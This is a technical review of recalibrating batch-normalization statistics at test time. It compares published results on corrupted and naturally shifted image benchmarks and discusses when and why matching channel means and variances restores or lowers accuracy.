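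Burns and Steinhardt found that recalibration cut the ECE from 12.0% to 5.2% on ImageNet-C, from 21.5% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 25.0% to 15.2% on the corrupted version of TinyImageNet.

Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, because the gap shrinks if the network gets more images right at the same confidence. But Nado and colleagues found that prediction-time statistics also slightly lowered confidence on ImageNet-C, which narrowed the gap further. They compared the method with temperature scaling, a standard remedy that divides the network's outputs by a constant chosen on labeled data to make its confidence more accurate. Temperature scaling with source statistics worked less well under shift. One likely reason is that its constant is chosen on clean images and stays the same however severe the corruption is.

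Nado and colleagues' results for ensembles were less consistent. Each ensemble averaged the predictions of ten copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. On CIFAR-10-C, the Brier scores of ensembles with prediction-time statistics hardly changed as the corruption grew more severe. On ImageNet-C, the same combination gave the best accuracy and the best Brier score but a worse ECE than source statistics did. Nado and colleagues suspect a flaw in how the ECE groups predictions into bins. Underconfidence is another possible cause, because averaging ten networks already lowers confidence and recalibration lowers it further.

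### Is the comparison fair?

ImageNet-C originally tested networks on one image at a time. Schneider and colleagues call this the ad hoc scenario and argue that it underestimates robustness in many applications, because a camera with a dirty lens, for example, keeps producing similar images. They propose two more scores, one for networks that may adapt to 8 images at a time and one for networks that may adapt to all 50,000, and urge researchers to report both.

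However, an adapted network has information that its competitors lack, because the test images are sorted so that every batch contains a single corruption at a single severity. The network receives no label for the corruption, but most of the gain depends on the sorting. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, the ResNet-50's error was 61.1% with source statistics and 60.9% with target statistics.

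Nado and colleagues found the method less sensitive to sorting. When they combined as many as 19 corruptions in batches of 500, the benefit shrank, but prediction-time statistics still outperformed source statistics. They mainly compared confidence calibration, which could improve even where error hardly changes, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

The images used to recompute the statistics must have the same corruption as the test images, but they don't have to be the test images themselves. Benz and colleagues got most of the gain from 32 images per condition. Nado and colleagues computed statistics from the first batch of each condition, reused them for all later batches, and lost very little accuracy.

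Comparing an adapted network with an unadapted one can also give a misleading picture of training methods. Robust training still helps after recalibration. With target statistics, a standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 62.2 and an AugMix network has 51.0. Comparing the adapted standard network with an AugMix network that uses source statistics (65.3) would hide this benefit. The ranking of training methods can also depend on which statistics are used. Combined training on adversarial noise and stylized images has a lower mCE than AugMix with source statistics (60.7 against 65.3) but a higher one with target statistics (53.6 against 51.0).

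Burns and Steinhardt doubt that the benchmark gains justify relying on the method where safety is at stake. They argue that a self-driving car will meet shifts nobody foresaw, and that it may be hard to tell whether such a shift affects all images alike, as each ImageNet-C condition roughly does. Schneider and colleagues limit their claim to "many (but not all)" applications. Adapted scores are good evidence of how a model will perform on a steady stream of similar images from a fixed camera, but poor evidence of how it will perform in a service that receives unrelated photographs from many users.

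### Recalibration against methods that also update weights

Since 2020, researchers have developed many methods that go further and adjust a network's weights on unlabeled test data. TENT, the best known, normalizes with the current batch's statistics and also updates the affine parameters by gradient descent to make the network's predictions more confident. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, collects results at the highest corruption severity. The tests presented the 15 corruptions one after another, and methods that update weights kept their changes from one corruption to the next.

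| Error at the harshest severity (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| Recalibration alone | 20.4 | 35.8 | 65.2 |
| TENT | 20.7 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| Best method that updates weights, on the same network | 13.9 | 28.9 | 54.8 |

Among methods that update the weights of the same convolutional networks, the best on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C is RMT, which trains the network on the predictions of a second, more slowly changing copy of itself. The best on CIFAR-100-C is RoTTA, which also keeps a small memory of recent images balanced across the predicted classes. A method that keeps the weights fixed and learns a pattern to add to the input did slightly better there, with an error of 28.5%. The lowest error in the survey on CIFAR-10-C is 12.6%, from Continual-MAE, but it used a vision transformer, which has no batch normalization.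 On the same convolutional networks, recalibration alone achieves 78% of the error reduction of the best weight-updating method on CIFAR-10-C and about 60% on the other two datasets. It is no longer competitive with the leading methods, but it still provides most of the improvement with much less computation. RMT and similar methods also need about twice the memory, because they store two copies of the network.

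TENT's advantage over recalibration alone is small. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured a mean gain of 13.3 points for TENT (confidence interval 10.3 to 16.3) and 12.2 for recalibration (9.4 to 15.1). They decline to rank the two because the intervals overlap, which seems too cautious. The intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave much more room for improvement than others, and both methods were tested on the same corruptions. TENT's average gain was larger at all five severities, by 0.5 points at the mildest and 1.9 at the harshest, and in all four corruption families. However, the study covers only one network and one benchmark.

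It also tested EATA, a variant of TENT that skips images with uncertain predictions and images that resemble earlier ones. EATA gained 12.3 points and differed from plain recalibration by only 0.09 points on average, which suggests that it skipped so many images that its weight updates had almost no effect. This may be specific to the paper's reimplementation of EATA, which had an error of 20.3% at the harshest severity. Maharana and colleagues report 17.8%, though in a test where updates carry over between corruptions.

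Carrying updates over from one corruption to the next seems to have hurt TENT. When Guha Majumdar and Saha started each corruption with a fresh copy of the network, TENT's error at the harshest severity was 18.6%, compared with 20.7% in the survey. Recalibration alone had an error of 20.4% in both. The survey also reports that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds through the corruptions without a reset. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse, but their longest run had only 256 batches, while ten rounds in batches of 200 take 7,500. Recalibration with the current batch carries nothing over, so it cannot deteriorate in this way. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's long run, its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 72.46% both when the noise first appeared and after 160 batches of other corruptions.

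## What happens on natural shifts?

Recalibration helps much less on natural shifts than on synthetic corruptions, and it sometimes lowers accuracy. On natural variants of ImageNet, its effect ranges from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.9, while a ResNet-50 gains 11.5 points on ImageNet-C. The most important factor seems to be whether the target images share a change in appearance, such as one caused by a different sensor. Many natural shifts and some synthetic ones lack such a change.

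### Variants of ImageNet

| Test set | Study | Network | Accuracy with source statistics (%) | With target statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Nado and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Burns and Steinhardt | ResNet-50 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-A | Nado and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| ObjectNet | Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
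| ImageNet-R | Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet (synthetic) | Burns and Steinhardt | ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The images in ImageNet-V2 look much like the training images, so the source statistics still fit them, and replacing those statistics with a noisier estimate can only do harm. Nado and colleagues, who used batches of 100 in their main ImageNet tests, found that recomputing the statistics caused a drop of 3.7 points with a single network and 3.4 with an ensemble of ten. Schneider and colleagues tried a range of batch sizes and found that the drop shrank as the batches grew, until the recomputed and source statistics performed about equally well. They saw the same pattern on the ordinary ImageNet validation images.

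Burns and Steinhardt used the whole test set of 10,000 images and still lost 2.3 points of accuracy, so noise does not explain their result. They attribute the loss to images being prepared differently in training and testing. Correcting for this difference raised accuracy to 63.8%, or 60 more correct images than with source statistics. There is thus little sign of a shift in ImageNet-V2 that new means and variances could correct.

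On ImageNet-A, recomputing the statistics makes almost no difference to accuracy. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 still got more than 99% of the images wrong. The set consists of images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, so Nado and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 instead. They report that target statistics outperformed source statistics and suggest that the source statistics may not represent such unusual images. But the gain was only 0.07 percentage points, or about five images out of 7,500. The effect on confidence was clearer. The network was still nearly always wrong, but its predictions were less confident, which lowered the expected calibration error from 40.7% to 29.0%.

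Schneider and colleagues tested 109 ObjectNet classes that clearly match ImageNet classes and found a small gain, with error falling from 78.2% to 76.0%. Error improved only with batches of more than about 64 to 128 images, compared with about 8 on ImageNet-C. Rotation, background and viewpoint are random in ObjectNet, so each image differs from the training data in its own way.

ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, shows the largest gain of the natural sets. With statistics from 2,048 images at a time, the ResNet-50's error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%. The seven more robust networks that Schneider and colleagues tested also improved, by 1.8 to 5.3 points. The best of them, a larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, reduced its error from 47.9% to 44.0%. Recalibration began to help on ImageNet-R once it had more than 32 images.

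Stylized ImageNet is a useful comparison because it is synthetic and changes almost nothing except texture and style. Burns and Steinhardt note that recalibration raised accuracy by 43% in relative terms, compared with 23% on ImageNet-C, and take this as evidence that it mainly corrects style and other local image features. But the relative gain looks large because accuracy started so low. The absolute gain was 3.1 points, less than on ImageNet-R, and the network still got nine out of ten images wrong. Each image also takes its style from a different painting, so the shift is only partly shared across images.

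### Networks that do not use batch statistics

Schneider and colleagues also trained two ResNet-50 networks without batch normalization. One used group normalization, which computes means and variances over groups of channels within a single image. The other used Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that the network can train without normalization. Neither has source statistics that could become outdated. The comparison covers ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and a version of ImageNet-C with all corruptions and severities shuffled together.

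| ResNet-50 error (%) | ObjectNet | Shuffled ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, source statistics | 78.2 | 61.1 | 63.8 |
| Batch normalization, target statistics | 76.0 | 60.9 | 59.9 |
| Group normalization | 70.8 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Fixup | 71.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 |

On ObjectNet, group normalization without any adaptation beat recalibration by 5.2 points. Recalibration did better on ImageNet-R and on the ordinary, sorted ImageNet-C, where its mCE was 62.2, against 72.4 for group normalization and 72.0 for Fixup. Better overall accuracy would not explain the ObjectNet result, at least for Fixup, whose error on ordinary ImageNet was 24.2%, slightly worse than the batch-normalized network's 23.9%. However, Schneider and colleagues trained the group-normalized and Fixup networks themselves and took the batch-normalized one from torchvision. The training recipes differed,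 so the type of normalization may not account for the whole gap.

### From photographs to clip art

Domain adaptation researchers often use datasets that show the same classes in several domains. Office-Home has about 15,600 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. PACS has seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four existing photograph collections that share five classes.

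You, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, trained a ResNet-50 on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested it on the remaining one. Using target statistics lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 63.9% on Office-Home, from 85.3% to 83.7% on PACS, and from 77.2% to 57.9% on VLCS. Target statistics were still worse on Office-Home with batches of 200, so small batches are not the main problem. They do not explain the much larger drop on VLCS. One possible reason is that its domains contain the five classes in different proportions, which would change the means even if the photographs looked alike.

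A further experiment by You and colleagues suggests what goes wrong. They trained a new classifier, with labels, on the internal features that the network computes for target images. On every task they tried, this classifier made fewer errors when the network used target statistics instead of source statistics. Recalibration thus seems to have made the features more useful for telling the target classes apart, but less usable by the old classifier, which had learned from features normalized with source statistics. The researchers conclude that the new statistics do not match the old weights and recommend mixing source and target statistics.

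Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 13 adaptation methods on corruptions and natural shifts under the same conditions. Each network was trained on one domain and tested on another. Normalizing each batch of 64 test images by its own statistics raised accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity from 18.2% to 31.7%. On Office-Home, average accuracy fell from 59.8% to 59.3%. On DomainNet126, a larger dataset with 126 classes in four domains, it rose from 56.7% to 59.0%.

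Results varied widely around these averages. On Office-Home, accuracy rose in five of the twelve transfers and fell in seven. The largest gain was 2.3 points, from clip art to art, and the largest loss was 5.2 points, from art to product pictures. On DomainNet126, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 8.7.

Yu and colleagues suggest that natural shifts do not change the means and variances much. That may be part of the explanation, but Li and colleagues could tell Caltech-256 from Bing by these statistics alone, even though recalibration clearly helped in only one direction between the two datasets.

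Another method in the benchmark, T3A, performs well where recalibration does not. It leaves the features and source statistics unchanged and adjusts only the final classifier, using a prototype, or typical set of features, for each class. T3A raised accuracy by 4.0 points on Office-Home, to 63.8%, and by 4.6 points on DomainNet126, to 61.3%. It had no effect on ImageNet-C and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 37.7%. These results fit the explanation from You and colleagues, since much of the available improvement on the domain-transfer sets seems to come from changing how the classifier uses the features.

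### Driving scenes

A car maker might train a network on images from some cities and cameras, then use it in other cities with other cameras. In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of shift on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They took a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of urban street photographs, and tested it on two other sets of real photographs, BDD-100K and Mapillary, and two sets of computer-generated scenes, GTAV and SYNTHIA. The scores are mean intersection over union, the measure of overlap used in the satellite experiment, and higher is better.

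| Test set | Source statistics | Target statistics, batches of 2 | Batches of 4 | Batches of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (no shift) | 76.2 | 72.9 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| BDD-100K | 43.5 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Mapillary | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| GTAV | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| SYNTHIA | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

The Cityscapes row shows how much accuracy the network loses merely because it estimates the statistics from a few images. It loses 3.2 points with two images and 0.7 with eight. Two images give each channel many thousands of activations, but these come from only two scenes, so they are a poor sample of streets in general. With eight images, recalibration raised the score by 2.9 points on BDD-100K, 3.2 on SYNTHIA and 1.1 on GTAV.

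On Mapillary, the score was still 5.0 points lower with eight images, a much larger drop than a small sample caused on Cityscapes. Mapillary's photographs come from many contributors with different cameras, so images in the same batch may need different corrections. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

You and colleagues report much larger gains in the opposite direction, from computer-generated scenes to photographs. Their network was trained on GTA5, a set of frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and its score rose from 28.4 to 43.9 on Cityscapes, by 9.1 points on BDD-100K and by 10.3 points on Mapillary. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Lim and colleagues, because the source statistics kept 70% of the weight. Most classes improved on Cityscapes, but by very different amounts. Road rose from 39.7 to 87.0 and sky from 39.8 to 77.4, while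 person rose only from 58.6 to 65.6. Road and sky are large surfaces with little shape, so a network probably has to recognize them by color and texture. If so, a game's uniform rendering style would affect them most, and correcting the channel statistics would help them most.

### What happens when corruptions are mixed

Natural images differ from training images in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference prevents recalibration from working. The shuffled version of ImageNet-C isolates the effect of mixing different corruptions within a batch. Mixing alone removed nearly all the benefit, even though every corruption was synthetic. Schneider and colleagues conclude that recalibration helps only with systematic shifts.

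Nado and colleagues, by contrast, still saw a benefit with up to 19 types of corruption in a batch. The disagreement may come from what they measured, since their written result is about confidence calibration. On ImageNet-V2, their single network's expected calibration error improved from 8.5% to 6.5% even though its accuracy fell.

That cannot be the full explanation, because Lim and colleagues found a clear gain in accuracy with mixed batches. They combined 15 corruptions in batches of 200 images:

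| Error (%) | Source statistics | Target statistics, one corruption per batch | Target statistics, 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 18.3 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 39.3 | 39.9 |

Mixing removed only about a tenth of the improvement. Lim and colleagues used only the highest severity, whereas Schneider and colleagues mixed all five. Mildly corrupted images are close to the training data, so the source statistics suit them fairly well, and statistics that also reflect severely corrupted images may suit them worse. When every image is severely corrupted, the source statistics are wrong for nearly all of them. Severity is therefore a likely explanation, but it is not established because the two tests also used different datasets and networks.

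A batch that mixes corruptions can still benefit from target statistics. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source data. One corruption adds 1 to every activation, another adds 3, and each affects half of the batch. The target mean is then 2, and the target variance is also 2 (1 within each half plus 1 from the difference between their means). After normalization with source statistics, the two halves have means of 1 and 3. With target statistics, their means are about -0.7 and 0.7, because the layer has removed their shared shift.

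Suppose one corruption subtracts 2 and the other adds 2. The target mean is still 0, so correcting the mean changes nothing. The variance rises to 1 + 4 = 5, and the layer divides every activation by about 2.2, which shrinks the differences that later layers rely on.

### Systematic changes of appearance

A shift can therefore be more or less systematic, whether it is synthetic or natural. Recomputing the statistics barely helps on shuffled ImageNet-C, which is synthetic, but it gave one of the largest improvements in this literature on Li and colleagues' change of satellite, which was natural. Changes of scanner or hospital can also affect many images in a similar way. Synthetic benchmarks look more favorable mainly because their creators apply one distortion at a time and researchers test each distortion separately.

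The change also has to be in appearance, meaning color, contrast, texture or sharpness. Rescaling a channel with a new mean and variance won't enable the network to recognize a chair from an unfamiliar angle, so ObjectNet would probably remain difficult even if every object in a batch were rotated the same way. Burns and Steinhardt similarly argue that more abstract changes may not show up in the activations if the network never learned to detect the relevant features.

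Office-Home is the hardest case to reconcile with this view. When clip art was the target, recalibration helped by 2.1 points if the network had learned from real-world photographs but hurt by 2.8 points if it had learned from art. Many clip art images share a recognizable look, but clip art also simplifies shapes and leaves out backgrounds, and its images vary a great deal among themselves. A shared style therefore does not guarantee a gain, and a domain's name is a poor guide to how much of the shift its images have in common. A small labeled sample from the target domain would show more reliably whether recalibration helps there.

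## Why can matching means and variances restore accuracy?

Recalibration works to the extent that a shift in the data has scaled all of a channel's activations by the same factor and moved them by the same amount. Normalizing with the new means and variances reverses such a change, so the learned weights work as they did before. Image corruptions seem to cause a good deal of this kind of change, along with other changes that recalibration cannot reverse.

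### The exact condition

Suppose a shift turns every activation x in a channel into ax + b, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for all images and all positions. If μ and σ are the source mean and standard deviation, then:

target mean = aμ + b, target standard deviation = aσ

((ax + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

The right-hand side is the layer's standardized value before the shift, so recalibration undoes the shift completely, as in the earlier example with 0.5x + 3. The small constant ε makes a slight difference if the variance is tiny. Each channel may have its own a and b. If a were negative, the standardized values would have the wrong sign, and if a were zero, the channel would be constant and its information lost.

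A uniform change in contrast and brightness meets this condition in the first layer. A filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, so if every pixel value p becomes ap + b, the sum x becomes ax + bW, where W is the total of the filter's weights. The exceptions are image borders, where networks usually add zeros, and pixels already at maximum brightness. Blur and noise do not meet the condition, because blur mixes neighboring pixels and noise changes each pixel by a different random amount.

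Burns and Steinhardt work out what happens when a shift only roughly meets the condition. Suppose x becomes ax + b + e, where the error e averages zero, never exceeds r in size and is uncorrelated with x. Let x̂ be the recalibrated activation, converted back to the source scale, and measure x from its mean. If δ = r / (aσ) is below 1, then

|x̂ − x| ≤ 2|x|δ + (r / a)(1 + 2δ)

With a = 0.5, σ = 1 and r = 0.05, an activation one standard deviation from the mean ends up at most 0.32 away from its old value. A direct calculation gives about 0.1, so the bound is loose. The important term is r / a. If a corruption weakens a channel's signal, a is small, and recalibration amplifies the noise along with the signal.

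### How much does the rest of the distribution matter?

Two channels can have the same mean and variance but distributions of different shapes. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) matched the whole shape. They recorded the percentiles of each channel's activations on 10,000 training images, then mapped the current batch's percentiles onto them at test time. In theory, this reverses any shift that keeps a channel's activations in the same order, even a nonlinear one. In their simplified model of a network, matching only the mean and variance leaves some error unless the shift has the form ax + b.

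In practice, matching percentiles was only slightly more accurate overall than matching means and variances. At medium severity on ImageNet-C, a batch-normalized ResNet-50 had 41.6% accuracy without adaptation, 53.1% with the mean and variance of each batch, and 54.4% with percentiles. Matching means and variances thus gave 11.5 of the 12.8 points gained with percentiles. On two kinds of blur, matching percentiles was worse, by 2.1 and 2.7 points.

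ResNet-50 networks typically classify about 76% of clean images correctly, so accuracy was still about 20 points below that level even though every channel had nearly the right distribution. Most of the remaining loss must come from information that the corruption destroyed or from something that correcting each channel separately cannot fix.

The shape of the distribution also affects how well a small batch estimates the mean. In *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, Kimura (2025) derives approximations that account for skewness and higher moments.

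### Range, style and prevalence

The algebra shows which changes recalibration can reverse, but it does not explain why real distribution shifts should resemble a scaling and an offset, or why reversing them should improve predictions. Researchers have offered several explanations.

Nado and colleagues focus on the range of the activations. Under a shift, activations can move outside the values that occurred in training, and the later layers were not trained on such inputs. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, target statistics brought the activations much closer to their training range than source statistics did. They also estimated how far each corruption moved the last hidden layer's activations from their training distribution. Brier scores tended to be higher (worse) where the activations had moved further, and target statistics reduced both the distance and the scores.

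Keeping activations in the range seen during training cannot fully explain the restored accuracy, because replacing every activation with its channel's training mean would also do that, yet it would erase everything the network had detected. Nado and colleagues add that recalibrated activations tend to fall in regions where the network's predictions are less confident, rather than in regions where it is confidently wrong.

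Nado and colleagues do not fully explain this effect, but they point out that dividing by the standard deviation acts like temperature scaling that adapts to each batch. If noise doubles a channel's standard deviation, dividing by the recomputed value halves the differences between classes in that channel, which should make the final probabilities less extreme. Their experiment with ε, the small constant added to the variance, fits this idea because a larger ε also shrinks a layer's outputs. They could raise ε to about 100 times its default before accuracy collapsed, and confidence calibration noticeably improved.

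Benz and colleagues explain the effect in terms of style. Earlier research on image generation had found that changing the means and variances of a network's channels changes a picture's style, while the standardized activations carry its content. Benz and colleagues suggest that batch-normalization statistics likewise reflect the style of a batch. They compared the statistics of clean batches and batches with Gaussian noise in one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two batches of different images had similar statistics if both were clean or both were noisy. The statistics of a clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same images.

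This is weaker support than it looks. Random batches from 1,000 classes have much the same content on average, so we can infer little from the comparison about a batch that contains only dogs. It also covers only one layer and one corruption. A second measurement is more convincing because it is made on individual images. Benz and colleagues compared the features of each clean image with those of its noisy version, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. Recalibration raised the similarity at all five severities.

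Burns and Steinhardt consider how a changed mean affects the evidence in an image. Suppose a channel responds to green, and green images in the training data were often of frogs. If every image becomes greener, a moderately green image is no longer evidence of a frog, though a very green one still is. Subtracting the new mean makes this correction. Using the new variance helps when a pattern becomes fainter. For example, blurring weakens an edge detector's responses, and dividing by their smaller standard deviation restores their usual size.

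Recomputing the statistics has been described as a kind of style transfer, from the target data back to the source data. Researchers had already shown that matching the batch-normalization statistics of two images is enough to give one the style of the other. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, so many of their channels probably respond to style.

The frog argument is the most useful of these because it explains why a new mean should make predictions more accurate, not just bring activations closer to their training values. It assumes that the images became greener for a reason unrelated to their classes. If they are greener because more of them show frogs, subtracting the new mean removes real evidence about the class.

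### Predicting error from the statistics

If changed means and variances cause errors, larger changes should cause more errors. Schneider and colleagues tested this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability in one distribution has to move, on average, to turn it into another. For two Gaussians, or bell curves, it is

W² = (μ_s − μ_t)² + (σ_s − σ_t)²

In the earlier example, where the mean went from 2 to 4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, W² is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 and W is about 2.1. Schneider and colleagues divided W² by the source variance so that channels with large activations would not dominate. They also set the covariances between channels in the general formula to zero, so the total squared distance is the sum of the channels' squared distances. They then averaged the distance over all layers.

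Within a family of corruptions, the ResNet-50's error rose almost linearly with this distance. The researchers fitted a line to the five severities of one corruption per family and used it to predict errors on the family's other corruptions. The middle columns of the table show errors on corrupted images, and the last column comes from a reversed test on clean images.

| Corruption family | Predicted error, source statistics (%) | Actual error, source statistics (%) | Actual error, target statistics (%) | Error on clean images with the corrupted images' statistics (%) |
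|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 69.7 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 93.6 |
| Blur | 54.5 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| Weather | 42.9 | 53.9 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Digital | 52.0 | 54.4 | 41.5 | 46.2 |

The predictions were too low in all four families. For individual conditions, they were off by an average of 5.8 points for noise and 11.2 for weather. A single line for all corruptions would do worse, because error rose by about 25 points per unit of distance for noise and 38 for blur. The method could still give a rough warning when labels are unavailable, if someone has labeled images with a similar corruption.

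The correlation does not show that the statistics cause the errors. The error after recalibration also rises with the original distance, even though recalibration has replaced the statistics used to compute that distance. The distance must therefore partly reflect other aspects of a corruption's severity.

The reversed test is better evidence of a cause. Schneider and colleagues took networks with statistics from corrupted images and ran them on clean ones. The error rose from 23.9% to between 43.7% and 93.6%, depending on the family of corruption, even though nothing was wrong with the weights. Mismatched statistics alone can therefore greatly increase error.

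Li and colleagues measured a different distance, a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on the Office-31 photographs. AdaBN reduced it by 68 to 88% in the two layers they examined. But they reported this distance only for the transfers from Amazon to webcam and from Amazon to DSLR, and accuracy rose in both. The distance may have fallen just as much in the transfers where accuracy dropped.

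### Useful features survive the corruption

Schneider and colleagues also conclude that when recalibration corrects a prediction without retraining, the features needed for the right answer must have survived the corruption, and the old weights must still be able to use them. If the network had failed because it learned to rely on features that noise destroys, such as fine texture, new means and variances could not have helped, since they only rescale what the filters detect.

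Recalibrating a ResNet-50 changes only about 53,000 means and variances, while the network has 25.6 million learned weights. Li and colleagues argue that simple shifting and scaling can still be enough for a complicated change between domains. Their reasoning is that the network applies a nonlinear function after each normalization, so simple adjustments in many layers combine into a complicated one. This makes recalibration's success plausible, but adjusting two numbers per channel can still do only a small part of what retraining could.

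If recomputing the statistics does not improve accuracy, that does not prove the network failed to learn useful features. Schneider and colleagues infer from the poor results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet that the main problem there is the features the network learned. That may be right, especially for unusual viewpoints. However, You and colleagues found that target statistics made features more useful to a newly trained classifier even where the original classifier lost accuracy.

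### Correlations between channels

Recalibration treats each channel separately, so it cannot correct a change in how channels vary together. Suppose two channels, x₁ and x₂, are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A new camera's red sensor also picks up some green light, so the first channel becomes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Its mean is still 0, and its variance is still 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Recalibration therefore leaves both channels unchanged, although their correlation is now 0.6. Recovering x₁ would require subtracting 0.6 times the second channel from the first and dividing by 0.8, which is impossible when each channel is normalized separately.

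Nado and colleagues found signs of such changes in the ResNet-20. They computed the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer's activations and its eigenvalues, which give the variance along each principal direction. Using target statistics brought the eigenvalues closer to those of the training data, but a clear mismatch remained. They suggest this mismatch could explain the lower confidence after recalibration. The mismatch may be larger than the eigenvalues show, because two matrices can have the same eigenvalues but different principal directions.

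Li and colleagues left correlations uncorrected partly because a single batch has too few images to estimate them. This matters less for AdaBN, which can collect covariances over the whole target set, but there are still many more values to estimate. A layer with 2,048 channels has 4,096 means and variances, but about 2.1 million variances and covariances, so 32 images would no longer be nearly enough.

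Correcting correlations in the last layer alone seems to have little effect on accuracy. In the earlier tests, adding CORAL to AdaBN raised or lowered average accuracy by only half a point. When Li and colleagues trained on two Office-31 domains at once, adding CORAL raised the average from 83.6% to 84.4%.

In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) mix channels inside the network instead. They first measured how far Gaussian noise shifted the covariance matrices of a vision transformer's features. The shift grew with the severity of the noise and was largest in the early layers. They attribute this to changed correlations, but covariance matrices also contain each channel's variance, so the measure does not separate changes in correlation from changes in variance.

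Their method adds a term to the normalization layer's usual scale and offset. The term computes four weighted sums of all the channels and adds a weighted combination of them to each channel. With 768 channels, this takes 6,144 weights, while a full mixing matrix would take 589,824. To keep the method stable, one constraint prevents the new term from merely rescaling a channel, and another prevents a single direction from dominating.

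Jung and colleagues added this to five methods that update the affine parameters. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 4.0 points. TENT gained the most, rising from 51.2% to 55.2%, but nearly all of its gain came from snow and frost, where TENT alone had largely failed. Its accuracy fell on two of the three kinds of noise. ReCAP, the strongest of the five methods on its own, gained 0.9 points. With a full mixing matrix, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

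These results are only indirect evidence about recalibration. The networks had no batch normalization, and Jung and colleagues trained the mixing weights to make predictions more confident, not to match source correlations. LinearTCA, which they used for comparison, does align correlations, but only in the final features. It raised accuracy on the same transformer from 31.6% to 32.8%.

### Matching the whole without matching each class

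Even a perfect match between the overall distributions would not guarantee correct predictions. The overall, or marginal, distribution of a feature z is a mixture of the distributions for each class:

p(z) = Σ p(y) · p(z | y)

Different sets of class distributions can produce the same mixture. Suppose the source data has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with a feature value of −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and a shift swaps the two values. The marginal distribution stays the same, so recalibration changes nothing and a classifier that was right on the source data gets every prediction wrong.

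In a less extreme and more realistic case, the two classes are bell curves centered at −1 and +1, each with variance 0.25. The total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and a classifier that splits them at zero misclassifies 2.3% of examples. A corruption then moves the centers to −0.5 and +0.5 and raises the variance within each class to 1. The classifier now misclassifies 31%, but recalibration changes nothing because the overall mean is still zero and the total variance is still 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

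A theorem in *Mint* (2025) describes a similar loss in a simplified model of networks that link images to text. As corruption becomes more severe, differences between classes make up a smaller share of the variation in the image features. In simplified notation, that share is

m / (m + i + s²(d + n))

Here m is the separation between classes, i is irrelevant variation, s is severity, d is a displacement common to all images, and n is noise. Subtracting a new mean would remove d and so increase the share, but the share would still fall as s increases because n remains.

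Many papers on domain adaptation justify matching distributions with a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. According to the theorem, the target error is at most the sum of three terms: the source error, a distance between the two distributions, and λ, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both. Methods that match features are meant to reduce the distance and usually don't account for λ, which nobody can compute without target labels. In the example with swapped cats and dogs, the source error and the distance are both zero, but λ is 1 because any classifier that is right about the source data is wrong about the target data.

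Burns and Steinhardt point out that the theorem helps little even when λ is zero. The target error is then at most the source error plus the largest difference between source and target error for any available classifier. For a flexible network, that difference can be so large that the bound is useless.

If the shift turns every activation x into ax + b, recalibration restores each activation individually, and therefore the distribution of every class. Equal means and variances alone are much weaker evidence that the class distributions have been restored, because they can also occur when the classes have moved closer together or changed places.

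## When does recalibration lower accuracy?

Recalibration can lower accuracy when a channel's mean and variance have changed for a reason other than a uniform change in appearance. The layer subtracts the new mean whatever the cause, so it can shift activations that later layers were already handling correctly. Burns and Steinhardt identify three such causes, with a small calculation and an experiment for each. The target data may contain a different mix of classes, the shift may affect only part of each image, or it may affect some images differently from others. The last two can lower accuracy even when class frequencies and the relation from input to label stay the same.

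### A different mix of classes

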